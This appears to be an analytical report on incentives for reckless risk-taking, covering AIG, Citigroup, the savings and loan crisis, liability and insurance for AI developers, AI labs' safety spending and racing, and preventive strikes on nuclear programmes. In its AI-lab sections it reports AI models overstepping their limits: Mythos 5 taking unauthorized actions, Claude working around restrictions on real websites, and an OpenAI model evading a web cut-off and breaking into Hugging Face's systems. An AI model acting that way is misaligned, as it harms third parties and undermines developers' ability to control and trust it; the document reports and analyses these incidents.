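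Managers are rewarded for taking tail risks that investors can't see. Selling guarantees against default brings in steady fees that look like the result of skill, and it can take far longer than a manager's career to tell the difference. In one example, a manager who refuses to sell such guarantees has an 82% chance of looking worse after five years than one who sells them.

Rajan also described herding. A manager who loses money along with everyone else keeps their job, while one who bets against a boom may lose their customers before prices fall. Herding pushes prices further from what assets are worth, which makes a crash more likely. Rajan worried most about herding combined with hidden tail risk. Kohn (2005), in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper*, replied for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The reply started from Alan Greenspan's more optimistic belief that private interest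 and new technology generally serve a stable economy well.

Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, gave the best-known description of the pressure in July 2007: "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance." In 2010, he told the commission investigating the crisis that the remark concerned loans to heavily indebted companies, not mortgages. *Citigroup chiefs sorry for losses on mortgage securities* (The Irish Times, 2010) reports that he also said he had asked regulators to curb risky lending. According to the NZ Herald, he compared running a securities business to running a baseball team. He meant that staff could leave for a rival at any time, so a firm that stopped lending alone would lose the people it needed to start again. If this account is right, Prince was matching his rivals while asking for a rule that would apply to all of them.

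That explanation fits Citigroup's mortgage losses less well. They came mainly from collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans or bonds and divide the income into slices. The top slice is paid first, so it is supposed to be very safe. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's report, describes how everyone who made and sold CDOs earned fees based on volume, and Citigroup kept top slices because it trusted its own models. In 2007, the bank told investors that its investment arm had about $13 billion at risk in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged that this figure left out more than $39 billion in top slices and related promises. The government later gave Citigroup $45 billion in capital and agreed to share losses on about $300 billion of its assets.

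### AIG's credit protection business

The insurance group AIG sold a bet much like the one in the example. Its derivatives unit sold credit default swaps, in which the seller collects regular fees and pays the buyer if a bond or loan defaults. *AIG in Hindsight* (McDonald and Paulson, 2015) reports that the unit had sold protection on $527 billion of debt by the end of 2007. Most of this caused little trouble, but the $78 billion of protection on CDOs, many of them backed by mortgages, was dangerous.

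AIG's main advantage was its AAA credit rating, the highest there is, which let it borrow cheaply and promise payouts without setting much money aside. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2010) found in its review of the rescue that major banks could not compete with this. The unit's yearly operating income rose from $131 million in 1994 to $949 million in 2006.

The unit then lost $11.5 billion in 2007, twice its total net income for 1994 to 2006, and the swaps lost another $28.6 billion in 2008. It would have needed about 90 years to earn that combined $40.1 billion at its average rate of profit from 1994 to 2006. AIG also lent out bonds belonging to its life insurance companies and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage-related securities, which lost about $21 billion more.

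A shortage of cash finally broke AIG. Many of the swap contracts required it to hand over collateral when the CDOs fell in value, and more if its own credit rating fell. On 15 September 2008, all three main rating agencies downgraded the company. Buyers' total demands rose to $32 billion, from $23.4 billion three days earlier, and AIG was $12.4 billion short. The government stepped in the next day.

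The Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* puts government support for AIG at a peak of $182.3 billion committed and $141.8 billion paid out. The government eventually got back about $23.1 billion more than it had spent, but that figure doesn't account for the full economic cost of the rescue, including the risk that taxpayers took on.

AIG's shareholders did badly, since the government initially took almost 80% of the company. The firms that bought protection from AIG had relied on a seller that couldn't keep its promises, but they lost very little because the rescue paid AIG's creditors in full.

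AIG's executives seem to have been mistaken more than indifferent. They repeatedly said they expected no defaults on the securities. But the company became less careful as its position weakened. McDonald and Paulson report that more than half of its credit default swaps date from after its rating fell in 2005. The *Fact Sheet on AIGFP*, a defence of the former chief executive Hank Greenberg, blames the managers who took over when he left that March. It is not impartial, but the timing supports part of its case.

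The unit decided to stop selling this protection at the end of 2005, but according to the FCIC, Wall Street firms kept more of the risk themselves and went on making CDOs. One firm's restraint had very little effect, much as in Gan's model of AI labs.

### Whether recklessness paid

AIG and Citigroup are famous because they failed, so their cases don't show how such strategies usually turn out. Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2016), in *Why Does Fast Loan Growth Predict Poor Performance for Banks?*, studied 664 US banks between 1972 and 2013, including many that never got into trouble. They ranked the banks by how fast their lending had grown over three years and followed their shares for the next three. Shares in the fastest-growing quarter of banks returned 7.43 percentage points a year less than shares in the slowest. The gap was still 5.4 points after adjusting for size, valuation and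 recent share performance.

At first, the fast-growing banks looked better because they earned more on their assets and set aside less for bad loans. Three years later they were worse on both measures. The difference in share returns persists when recession years are excluded, so crashes alone don't explain it.

This is good evidence that rapid lending is a bad deal for people who buy the shares after the boom. It is much weaker evidence about owners who sold in time, or about whether the banks kept the customers they had won. It also doesn't show that the banks knew their loans were risky. A bank that knew should have set aside more money, so Fahlenbrach and colleagues lean towards excessive optimism as the explanation, although they can't rule out that managers hid the risk.

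Banks also seem to take fewer risks when they have more to lose. Michael Keeley's *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990) examined charter value, the value of the future profits a bank would lose if it failed, at large US banking companies in the 1970s and 1980s. Banks whose market value was high compared with their book value, a sign of a valuable charter, held more capital. They also paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought them safer. Good management might make a bank both valuable and safe, so the correlation doesn't prove that a valuable charter makes a bank more cautious. In the example, shareholders would refuse the bet if failure also cost them future profits worth more than 43.

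American savings banks in the 1980s show what happens when owners have nothing left to lose. They had made long-term, fixed-rate mortgages, and high interest rates around 1980 wiped out much of their capital. The FDIC, the US deposit insurer, reports in *History of the Eighties* (1997) that 415 savings banks with $220 billion in assets were insolvent at the end of 1982. Closing them would have cost about $25 billion, but their insurance fund had only about $6 billion, so regulators let most of them stay open.

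The bet in the example is worth 1.92 a year to the owner of an insolvent bank, however large the possible loss. New laws let savings banks make riskier loans, and insured deposits funded them. The industry's assets grew by 56% in three years, more than twice as fast as those of commercial banks. Weak savings banks also attracted deposits by offering high interest rates, which raised costs for sound competitors.

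Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, count 1,043 savings and loan failures between 1986 and 1995. They put the total cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. The total is roughly six times the 1983 estimate. Gambling by insolvent banks caused part of the increase, as did fraud and falling property prices.

### Who collects after a crash

Careful banks can lose market share during a boom and regain some of it in the crash. Berger and Bouwman (2013), in *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?*, studied US banks from 1984 to 2010. Small banks with more capital were more likely to survive and gain market share at all times, while for medium-sized and large banks this was true mainly during banking crises. In September 2008, for example, JPMorgan Chase paid $1.9 billion for the banking business of Washington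 Mutual, which had just failed with about $300 billion in assets.

Bailouts reduce this reward for caution. Citigroup's rivals could not take over its business because the government rescued it. If a disaster also ruins the careful bank, the reward disappears, as it did with shared risk in the 20-year example, because nobody is left to buy the failed competitor. This partly happened in 2008, when even sound banks struggled to borrow.

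Some people would gamble on a catastrophe even if they had to bear the loss themselves. In a 2022 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, said he would take a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying it, provided the new worlds didn't affect each other. He said he would also keep playing. Each round raises the expected value by 2%, but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is about 0.12%.

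FTX reached a valuation of $32 billion in less than three years, but it had secretly let Bankman-Fried's trading firm use customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud. Most customers eventually got back the dollar value of their accounts at the time of the collapse, with interest, but missed the later rise in cryptocurrency prices. His views on risk may help explain what he did, but many people who don't share them have also misused customers' money.

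### Making risk-takers pay

Capital requirements force shareholders to put more of their own money at risk. In the example, the bet becomes unattractive once equity exceeds 48, which is almost the entire possible loss. Real requirements are far lower and depend on regulators measuring risk correctly. Banks can also shift risk to firms the rules don't cover. AIG said that $379 billion of its $527 billion in protection served mainly to help buyers, mostly European banks, meet their capital requirements. Berger and Bouwman's results suggest that capital helps banks survive, but they don't show that any particular rule stops banks from seeking tail risks.

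Deferred pay is meant to make managers wait for their money until the results of their risks are known. The Los Angeles Times' *Two former Citigroup executives apologize for crisis and bailout* reports criticism of Prince and his colleague Robert Rubin for returning none of the tens of millions they had earned before the bank's fall, though Prince said that most of his wealth had disappeared. Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, found that banks whose chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the crisis, and perhaps did worse. This is not very surprising, because shareholders gain from the bet in the example. Pay that managers forfeit when creditors or taxpayers lose money should work better, but there is less evidence about it.

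Risk-based premiums charge a bank in advance for the losses it may impose on others. A fair premium in the example would be 1.80 a year, which would turn the shareholders' gain into a loss of 0.08. The United States introduced risk-based deposit insurance premiums in 1993, but most banks paid nothing between 1996 and 2006 because the insurance funds had reached their legal targets. So the boom before 2008 was a poor test of risk-based premiums.

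The best evidence supports making bankers personally liable. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran (2021), in *For Richer, for Poorer*, studied New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when new laws protected the property of bankers' wives from their husbands' creditors. The laws applied only to new marriages, so two otherwise similar bankers could have different amounts at stake. Banks run by bankers married under the new laws borrowed more heavily and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. Richard Grossman's *Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (2001) found that US banks took less risk in states where shareholders could lose twice their investment, except during widespread financial distress.

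### Liability and insurance for AI developers

AI developers face some of the same incentives. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that they may be unable to pay for the harm they could cause, may expect a government rescue, and may have overconfident founders. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes that governments require the main developers to buy catastrophe cover from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Each developer would then have a reason to watch the others, since one company's accident would cost them all.

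American nuclear power works in a similar way. Each plant's operator buys its own insurance, and all operators share any further cost of a serious accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. This pool is unusually large, but it would have covered only about a tenth of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan.

A hypothetical example illustrates the limits of liability. Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion. Each year, its systems have a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion accident, a 0.1% chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster, and a 0.1% chance of killing everyone.

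| Event | Expected harm per year | What the developer expects to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Disaster | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Extinction | Everyone's lives | Nothing |

Liability works properly for the accident, but for the disaster it makes the developer count only a tenth of the harm, because a court can't collect more than the company is worth. The developer's owners have some reason to avoid extinction because they would die too, but liability adds nothing to it, since no court would be left to collect damages.

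In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes a way around part of this problem. Courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. In the example, the developer ignores $4.5 billion a year of expected harm from the disaster. Courts could make up for this by adding $450 billion to the damages for each $10 billion accident, but that would take nearly everything the company has. It is hard to imagine a court doing this, and the company would have little left to pay damages for the risk of extinction. The method also depends on smaller accidents happening first, because a developer whose first serious failure is the fatal one would never pay.

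Tan argues that liability still deters developers because they can't know in advance that a failure would kill everyone. This helps only to the extent that measures against smaller failures also prevent the fatal one. They often will; better security, for instance, protects against both petty theft and the theft of a dangerous model. But a developer could also become very good at avoiding lawsuits while doing little about the dangers that would kill everyone, including anyone who might sue.

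Insurance has an advantage over liability alone because the developer pays before anything goes wrong. An insurer can also inspect the company, demand changes or refuse to cover it. But insurers have limited liability too, and they can badly underestimate a tail risk, as AIG did. An insurer with $50 billion in capital loses $50 billion whether the disaster costs $100 billion or $5 trillion. It will never pay a claim for extinction, so if insurers compete on price, the one that ignores that risk can offer the cheapest policy. A single mutual insurer would remove price competition but would still have no financial reason to charge for extinction risk.

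A government could charge developers a yearly fee for that risk, based on an estimate of the danger. This would avoid the need to collect damages after a catastrophe, but someone would have to make the estimate without any past extinctions to learn from, and developers would have an incentive to argue that it was too high. If the estimate were high enough, the fee would amount to a ban.

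## AI developers that spend less on safety

An AI company that does less safety work has more staff, computing power and time for building capable models. If making a system safer takes a lot of time or money, or makes it much less capable, a reckless developer can get ahead by leaving its system less safe. If that developer's model then helps someone make a biological weapon, or escapes human control, most of the harm falls on people outside the company.

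Developers publish little about what safety costs them. Most of the available figures come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which has an interest in looking careful.

### What safety work costs

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If a rival moved the same share from safety to capability research, and progress were proportional to computing power, it would finish a year's work about 22 days sooner. In Gan's model, where extra computing power brings diminishing returns, it would finish about 11 days sooner.

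This estimate covers one week at one company, and safety work is hard to separate from ordinary research. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI do not seem to have published comparable figures. In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a team studying how to control superhuman AI, but Fortune later reported that the team never got it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, but there seems to be no public count of how many work on safety there or at any other leading developer.

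Some safeguards also make a model more expensive to run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that programs called classifiers, which block help with biological weapons, accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. If a company used half its computing power to serve customers and moved that 5% to research, it would save about nine days a year by Gan's formula. The cost may fall. The classifiers Anthropic described in early 2025 needed 23.7% more computing power, while a research version from January 2026 needed about 1% more.

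The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave some testers less than a week to test its o3 model before release, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Shorter testing allows an earlier release, but it speeds up research much less, because other staff can work on the next model during testing.

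In August 2026, leading developers agreed to a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government up to 30 days with a nearly finished model, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but President Trump put off signing it after industry pushback, according to a consultant quoted in PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The arrangement seems to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so their developers would avoid even the shorter delay.

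Pauses in training have probably taken more time than any of this. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents it reported in late July 2026, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorized actions. It was the second of the leading developers to report such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic then delayed the start of its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that holds back a finished model loses revenue but can keep doing research.

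Companies can also have several reasons for a delay. Earlier in 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that officials worried about hacking and about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers.

| Safety measure | Reported cost | Time saved by skipping it |
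|---|---|---|
| Safety research | 6% of research computing power | 11 to 22 days a year |
| Classifiers | Up to about 5% of running costs | About 9 days a year |
| Testing before release | Days to months | Days to months per release, but little research time |
| Government review | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days per release, but little research time |
| Pause after the July incidents | Several weeks | At most several weeks |
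| Delay to the next training run | At least six weeks | Roughly six weeks, less whatever research continued |

### How this compares with the gap between leaders

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests of AI models into one index. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year. Epoch reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points more than the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That gap is a little over four months of progress at the usual rate, but OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable's score about a week later.

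If the two pauses had stopped all research at Anthropic, and the first had lasted four weeks, the items in the table other than testing and review would add up to about three months in a year. The actual total was probably much lower, since staff could keep improving their methods during the pauses.

So a developer that skipped this work could quite easily be first with a particular model, but its chance of winning the whole race would change less. In Gan's model, a six-week delay to one of three equal labs lowers that lab's chance of winning from 33% to about 31%. Repeated delays would add up, and the effect would be larger if a small lead in self-improving AI quickly became a big one.

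### Permission to match a careless rival

Some developers have said in advance that they might match a less careful competitor. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on models with dangerous capabilities, has included a clause that applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI wrote when it announced the policy that in that case "we may adjust our requirements."

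The clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards only if it rigorously confirms that the rival has released such a system, judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly acknowledges the change. OpenAI must also keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic had a policy at the time that allowed it, in a footnote, to lower its required safeguards in a similar situation. Google wrote that whether it adopted some protections might depend on whether others did.

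The argument that a developer's safety spending achieves little when its rivals are careless is strongest for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's model, refusing the same help protects fewer people. The argument is much weaker if the models themselves might escape control, because each careless system adds another chance of disaster. If three developers' models each had an independent 2% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one did would be 5.9%. If one developer made its model completely safe, the chance would fall to 4%, even if the other two changed nothing.

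OpenAI's second condition should rule out matching a rival's weaker safeguards in such a case, but OpenAI itself decides whether the condition is met. The fourth condition is weaker than it looks, because a company can lower its safeguards almost to the level of its most reckless rival's and still be slightly more protective.

### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. It removed this commitment in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the company instead promises safeguards, published evaluations and regular explanations of how it is handling risks in the new version.

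Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace. Time also reported that Anthropic would consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is consistent with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, in which a team with a big lead can take more safety precautions and still win.

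Anthropic made a similar argument in June, saying that a pause by one lab would only change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other. It also warned that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

The most obvious objection is that a pledge to pause places no burden on a company until it has to pause. A company that drops the pledge because rivals are moving fast is dropping it in the situation it was meant for. However, some people who promoted such policies never expected them to produce a long voluntary pause. They hoped governments would later turn the companies' practices into regulation.

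In Gan's model, restraint by one lab leads the other labs to slow down a little. But the lab that holds back gives up almost all chance of winning, which few companies would accept.

Anthropic's later pauses show that it will sometimes stop without having pledged to. But rivals can't plan around a pause they don't know is coming and that the company can end at any time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share offering documents, concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

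### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using its safety branding to win over investors, employees and the public. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

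The organizers made three more specific charges, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*:

- Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the AI safety researcher Nate Soares. Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI development to go as fast as possible, signed too, as did founders of other AI companies. They presumably don't all want the same thing from Anthropic, so the statement is better evidence of distrust than of support for any particular remedy.

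The first charge has some support in the company's own documents. Mowshowitz reads them as showing that Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company tells investors it will otherwise lose to its rivals. He also thinks Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But this doesn't show that Anthropic spends less on safety than its competitors, and the statement's introduction describes those competitors as racing too.

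Anthropic's defence is that careful companies can also make their rivals more careful, which Amodei (2026) calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so.

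This would lead companies to match each other's safer practices, which is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But the evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, and the method works only for practices that job candidates can see and care about. Amodei also admits that a company has more influence over others when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field.

### The White House accord

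The most formal attempt to get American developers to match each other's precautions is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The signers were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the chipmaker. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of controls and audits that they endorsed:

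1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls.
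4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but the accord is voluntary, creates no new regulatory requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it morally binding and told the companies to police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

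*Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that several of the accord's practices were already in place. The accord is therefore likely to make the most difference at the signer that was doing the least on safety. An outside auditor that has good access and can publish its findings could also make it harder for a company to cut corners secretly.

The accord sets no limit on speed and binds no Chinese developer, and in Gan's model audits alone do not slow a race. Careful companies therefore still have to worry about falling behind, and some say so. OpenAI and Anthropic both now want to pace development, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. But a company that wants a slower race may still refuse to be the first to slow down.

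### Whether safety work pays for itself

Some safety work also improves the product, a benefit this comparison has so far left out. In 2022, OpenAI researchers used human feedback to train a language model to follow instructions. The model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but people preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A developer that skipped this work to save time would have had a worse product.

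Safety work can also prevent expensive incidents. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI later put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so investors do not seem to have punished it severely.

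In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

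Letting a model use the real internet is presumably quicker than building a convincing imitation of it. In this case, the quicker method led to an investigation and to restrictions on later tests. No public estimate exists of how much time Anthropic lost, so it is impossible to say whether the shortcut saved time overall.

Suppose isolation takes a week to set up and an incident causes a four-week pause. Isolation then saves time on average if it lowers the chance of an incident by more than 25 percentage points. A reduction that large seems plausible, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed incidents in 2026 in which models reached outside systems during tests. But isolation can fail. Deutscher reports that an OpenAI model got around a mechanism meant to cut it off from the web and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

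The October case therefore gives some support to the view that safety work can pay for itself, but only for failures that a company can investigate and correct afterward. The actions left traces on other people's websites, Anthropic could work out what had happened, and everyone survived, so the procedure could be changed. Rocket engineers learned from crashes under similar conditions. If a model behaves well in every test and then causes a catastrophe, the company may have no earlier failure to learn from.

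### Protection that customers do not reward

Customers reward safety work mainly when it protects them. A bank that uses an AI agent wants it to follow instructions and keep account details private. The bank gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a virus, even though that refusal may matter far more to the world.

| Safety work | Who benefits most | Do customers reward it? |
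|---|---|---|
| Making a model follow instructions reliably | The customer | Yes |
| Protecting the customer's data | The customer | Yes |
| Keeping agents out of other companies' systems | Outsiders | Partly, because incidents bring bad publicity and lawsuits |
| Blocking help with biological weapons | Everyone | Very little |
| Slowing research until control methods catch up | Everyone | No, because they wait longer for a better model |

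Some safety work both serves customers and reduces catastrophic risk. Good security protects a customer's data and makes it harder for a hostile state to steal the model. Methods for making a model honest may improve its everyday work and reduce the danger of losing control of it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's approach looks good if AI safety mainly requires caring about it and operating very well, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. Competition for customers is likely to encourage the operational work but unlikely to fund much beyond it.

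Liability could make developers pay for some of the harm to outsiders, though not for the worst catastrophes. Without outside pressure, developers are most likely to drop safeguards that cost money on every request and attract no customers. Amodei worried in January 2026 that classifiers might create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by dropping them although all would be better off keeping them. If a company removed its classifiers, most customers would probably notice no change, except that its model might become slightly cheaper and refuse fewer harmless biology questions.

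## Air strikes and sabotage against nuclear programmes

When the market does not make a dangerous project safer, outsiders who fear it can try to wreck it. A *preventive strike* is an attack meant to stop a rival's project before it becomes a threat. States have attacked nuclear facilities often enough since 1942 to give a rough idea of how long such attacks delay a programme. Some strategists now want to threaten AI projects in a similar way.

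The attackers mostly saw themselves as the cautious side, trying to keep a bomb from a ruler who might use it. But the owner of a nuclear weapon chooses when to use it and would aim it at particular enemies, whereas the catastrophe in the race models is a risk everyone shares. These attacks are therefore better evidence about whether force can stop a project than about how much a reckless actor gains by pursuing one.

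### Heavy water in Norway

German physicists planned to use heavy water to slow neutrons in their wartime reactor. Their only source was a plant at Vemork in occupied Norway. British commandos set out to attack it in 1942, but their gliders crashed and the Germans executed the survivors. In February 1943, Norwegian saboteurs got inside and destroyed the equipment and the stock of heavy water.

The plant was running again within months. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on it in November, which set production back by a few months. The Germans then tried to ship the remaining heavy water to Germany, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it, killing 18 people.

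The German reactor never sustained a chain reaction, and a shortage of heavy water was one reason. Whether the attacks delayed a German bomb is much less clear, since Germany had not begun building the huge factories a bomb would have required. Even with a single target, the Allies needed three successful attacks to cut off the supply of heavy water.

### Two strikes on China that never happened

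President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) note in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* that Kennedy worried China's form of government and ideological fervour would make it more aggressive once it had a bomb. American officials sounded out Moscow about acting together but got no encouragement. They held back partly because they thought the military consequences would be too severe. China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

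A strike might have hit the wrong target. American analysts had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium.

The Soviet Union also considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites during the border fighting of 1969, by which time China had tested a hydrogen bomb. China agreed to border talks that autumn, perhaps partly because of the threat, but it kept building nuclear weapons. It has never used one, and its arsenal has so far done the United States much less harm than Kennedy feared, although one good outcome isn't enough to show that the danger was small.

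### The dispute over Osirak

In 1975, France agreed to sell Iraq a research reactor, usually called Osirak, which stood near Baghdad. *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005) describes how Israeli agents damaged the reactor's core with explosives in France in April 1979. Iranian jets hit the site in September 1980 but did little damage. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the reactor in less than two minutes, before it started operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

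Iraq did not retaliate, according to the BESA Center's *Israel’s Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran*. Libya wanted to bomb Israel's reactor at Dimona in response, but Iraq and the Soviet Union showed little interest in helping.

Supporters of the raid argue that it removed Iraq's route to a bomb. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said it delayed Iraq's programme by up to 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, a former White House official, argued that a shorter delay was enough because it lasted until the 1991 Gulf War, after which sanctions and inspections kept Iraq from building a bomb.

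This argument depends on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter collects several estimates, and the last column below shows how long the reactor would have taken under each one to make about 6 kg, the amount in the Trinity bomb.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 6 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 9 months |
| France | 4 kg | 18 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 3 years |
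| CIA | 1 kg | 6 years |

The US Congressional Research Service was even more doubtful, and thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to obtain enough material for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

Evading inspection would have been hard. French technicians worked at the reactor every day, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, planned regular visits. Reiter calculates that diverting enough plutonium for one weapon would have taken about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods. France could also have cut off the fuel. Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, and others nevertheless expected inspections to fail. Iraq had already kept inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after the Iranian raid, but some French technicians stayed throughout, and the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

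Others argue that the raid made Iraq more dangerous. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it triggered a secret weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. A decade later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the verge of being able to make a bomb. The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War* summarizes her view of the programme before the raid as "basically drifting".

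Some of the evidence does not fit that description. Reiter reports that in December 1979, 18 months before the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered scientists to build a nuclear weapon. Reiter still agrees that the raid may have increased Saddam's commitment, since Saddam then put more resources into the programme and moved it underground.

Much of the disagreement is about intentions, because a strike can change how badly a government wants a bomb as well as how long it would take to build one. If a country has a 20% chance of deciding to build a bomb and would need three years, it would have one for an average of 1.4 of the next ten years (0.2 × 7). If a strike adds two years to the work but raises the chance of trying to 60%, the average rises to 3 years (0.6 × 5). The strike would have to add about four years and eight months to keep the average at 1.4. But if the country was certain to try anyway,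 the same two-year delay would cut the average from 7 years to 5.

Braut-Hegghammer and Reiter seem to have the better case about the reactor, which was a poor and closely watched source of plutonium. It is harder to know what Saddam would have done without the raid. Pollack's argument also relies on luck, because Israel could not have known that Iraq would invade Kuwait nine years later, or that the resulting war would expose its secret programme.

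### A reactor in Syria

There is a much stronger case that Israel's second raid succeeded. In September 2007, its aircraft bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. According to Fuhrmann, President George W. Bush had refused an Israeli request to bomb it because he expected "severe blowback". But few leaders condemned the raid, and Syria did not retaliate.

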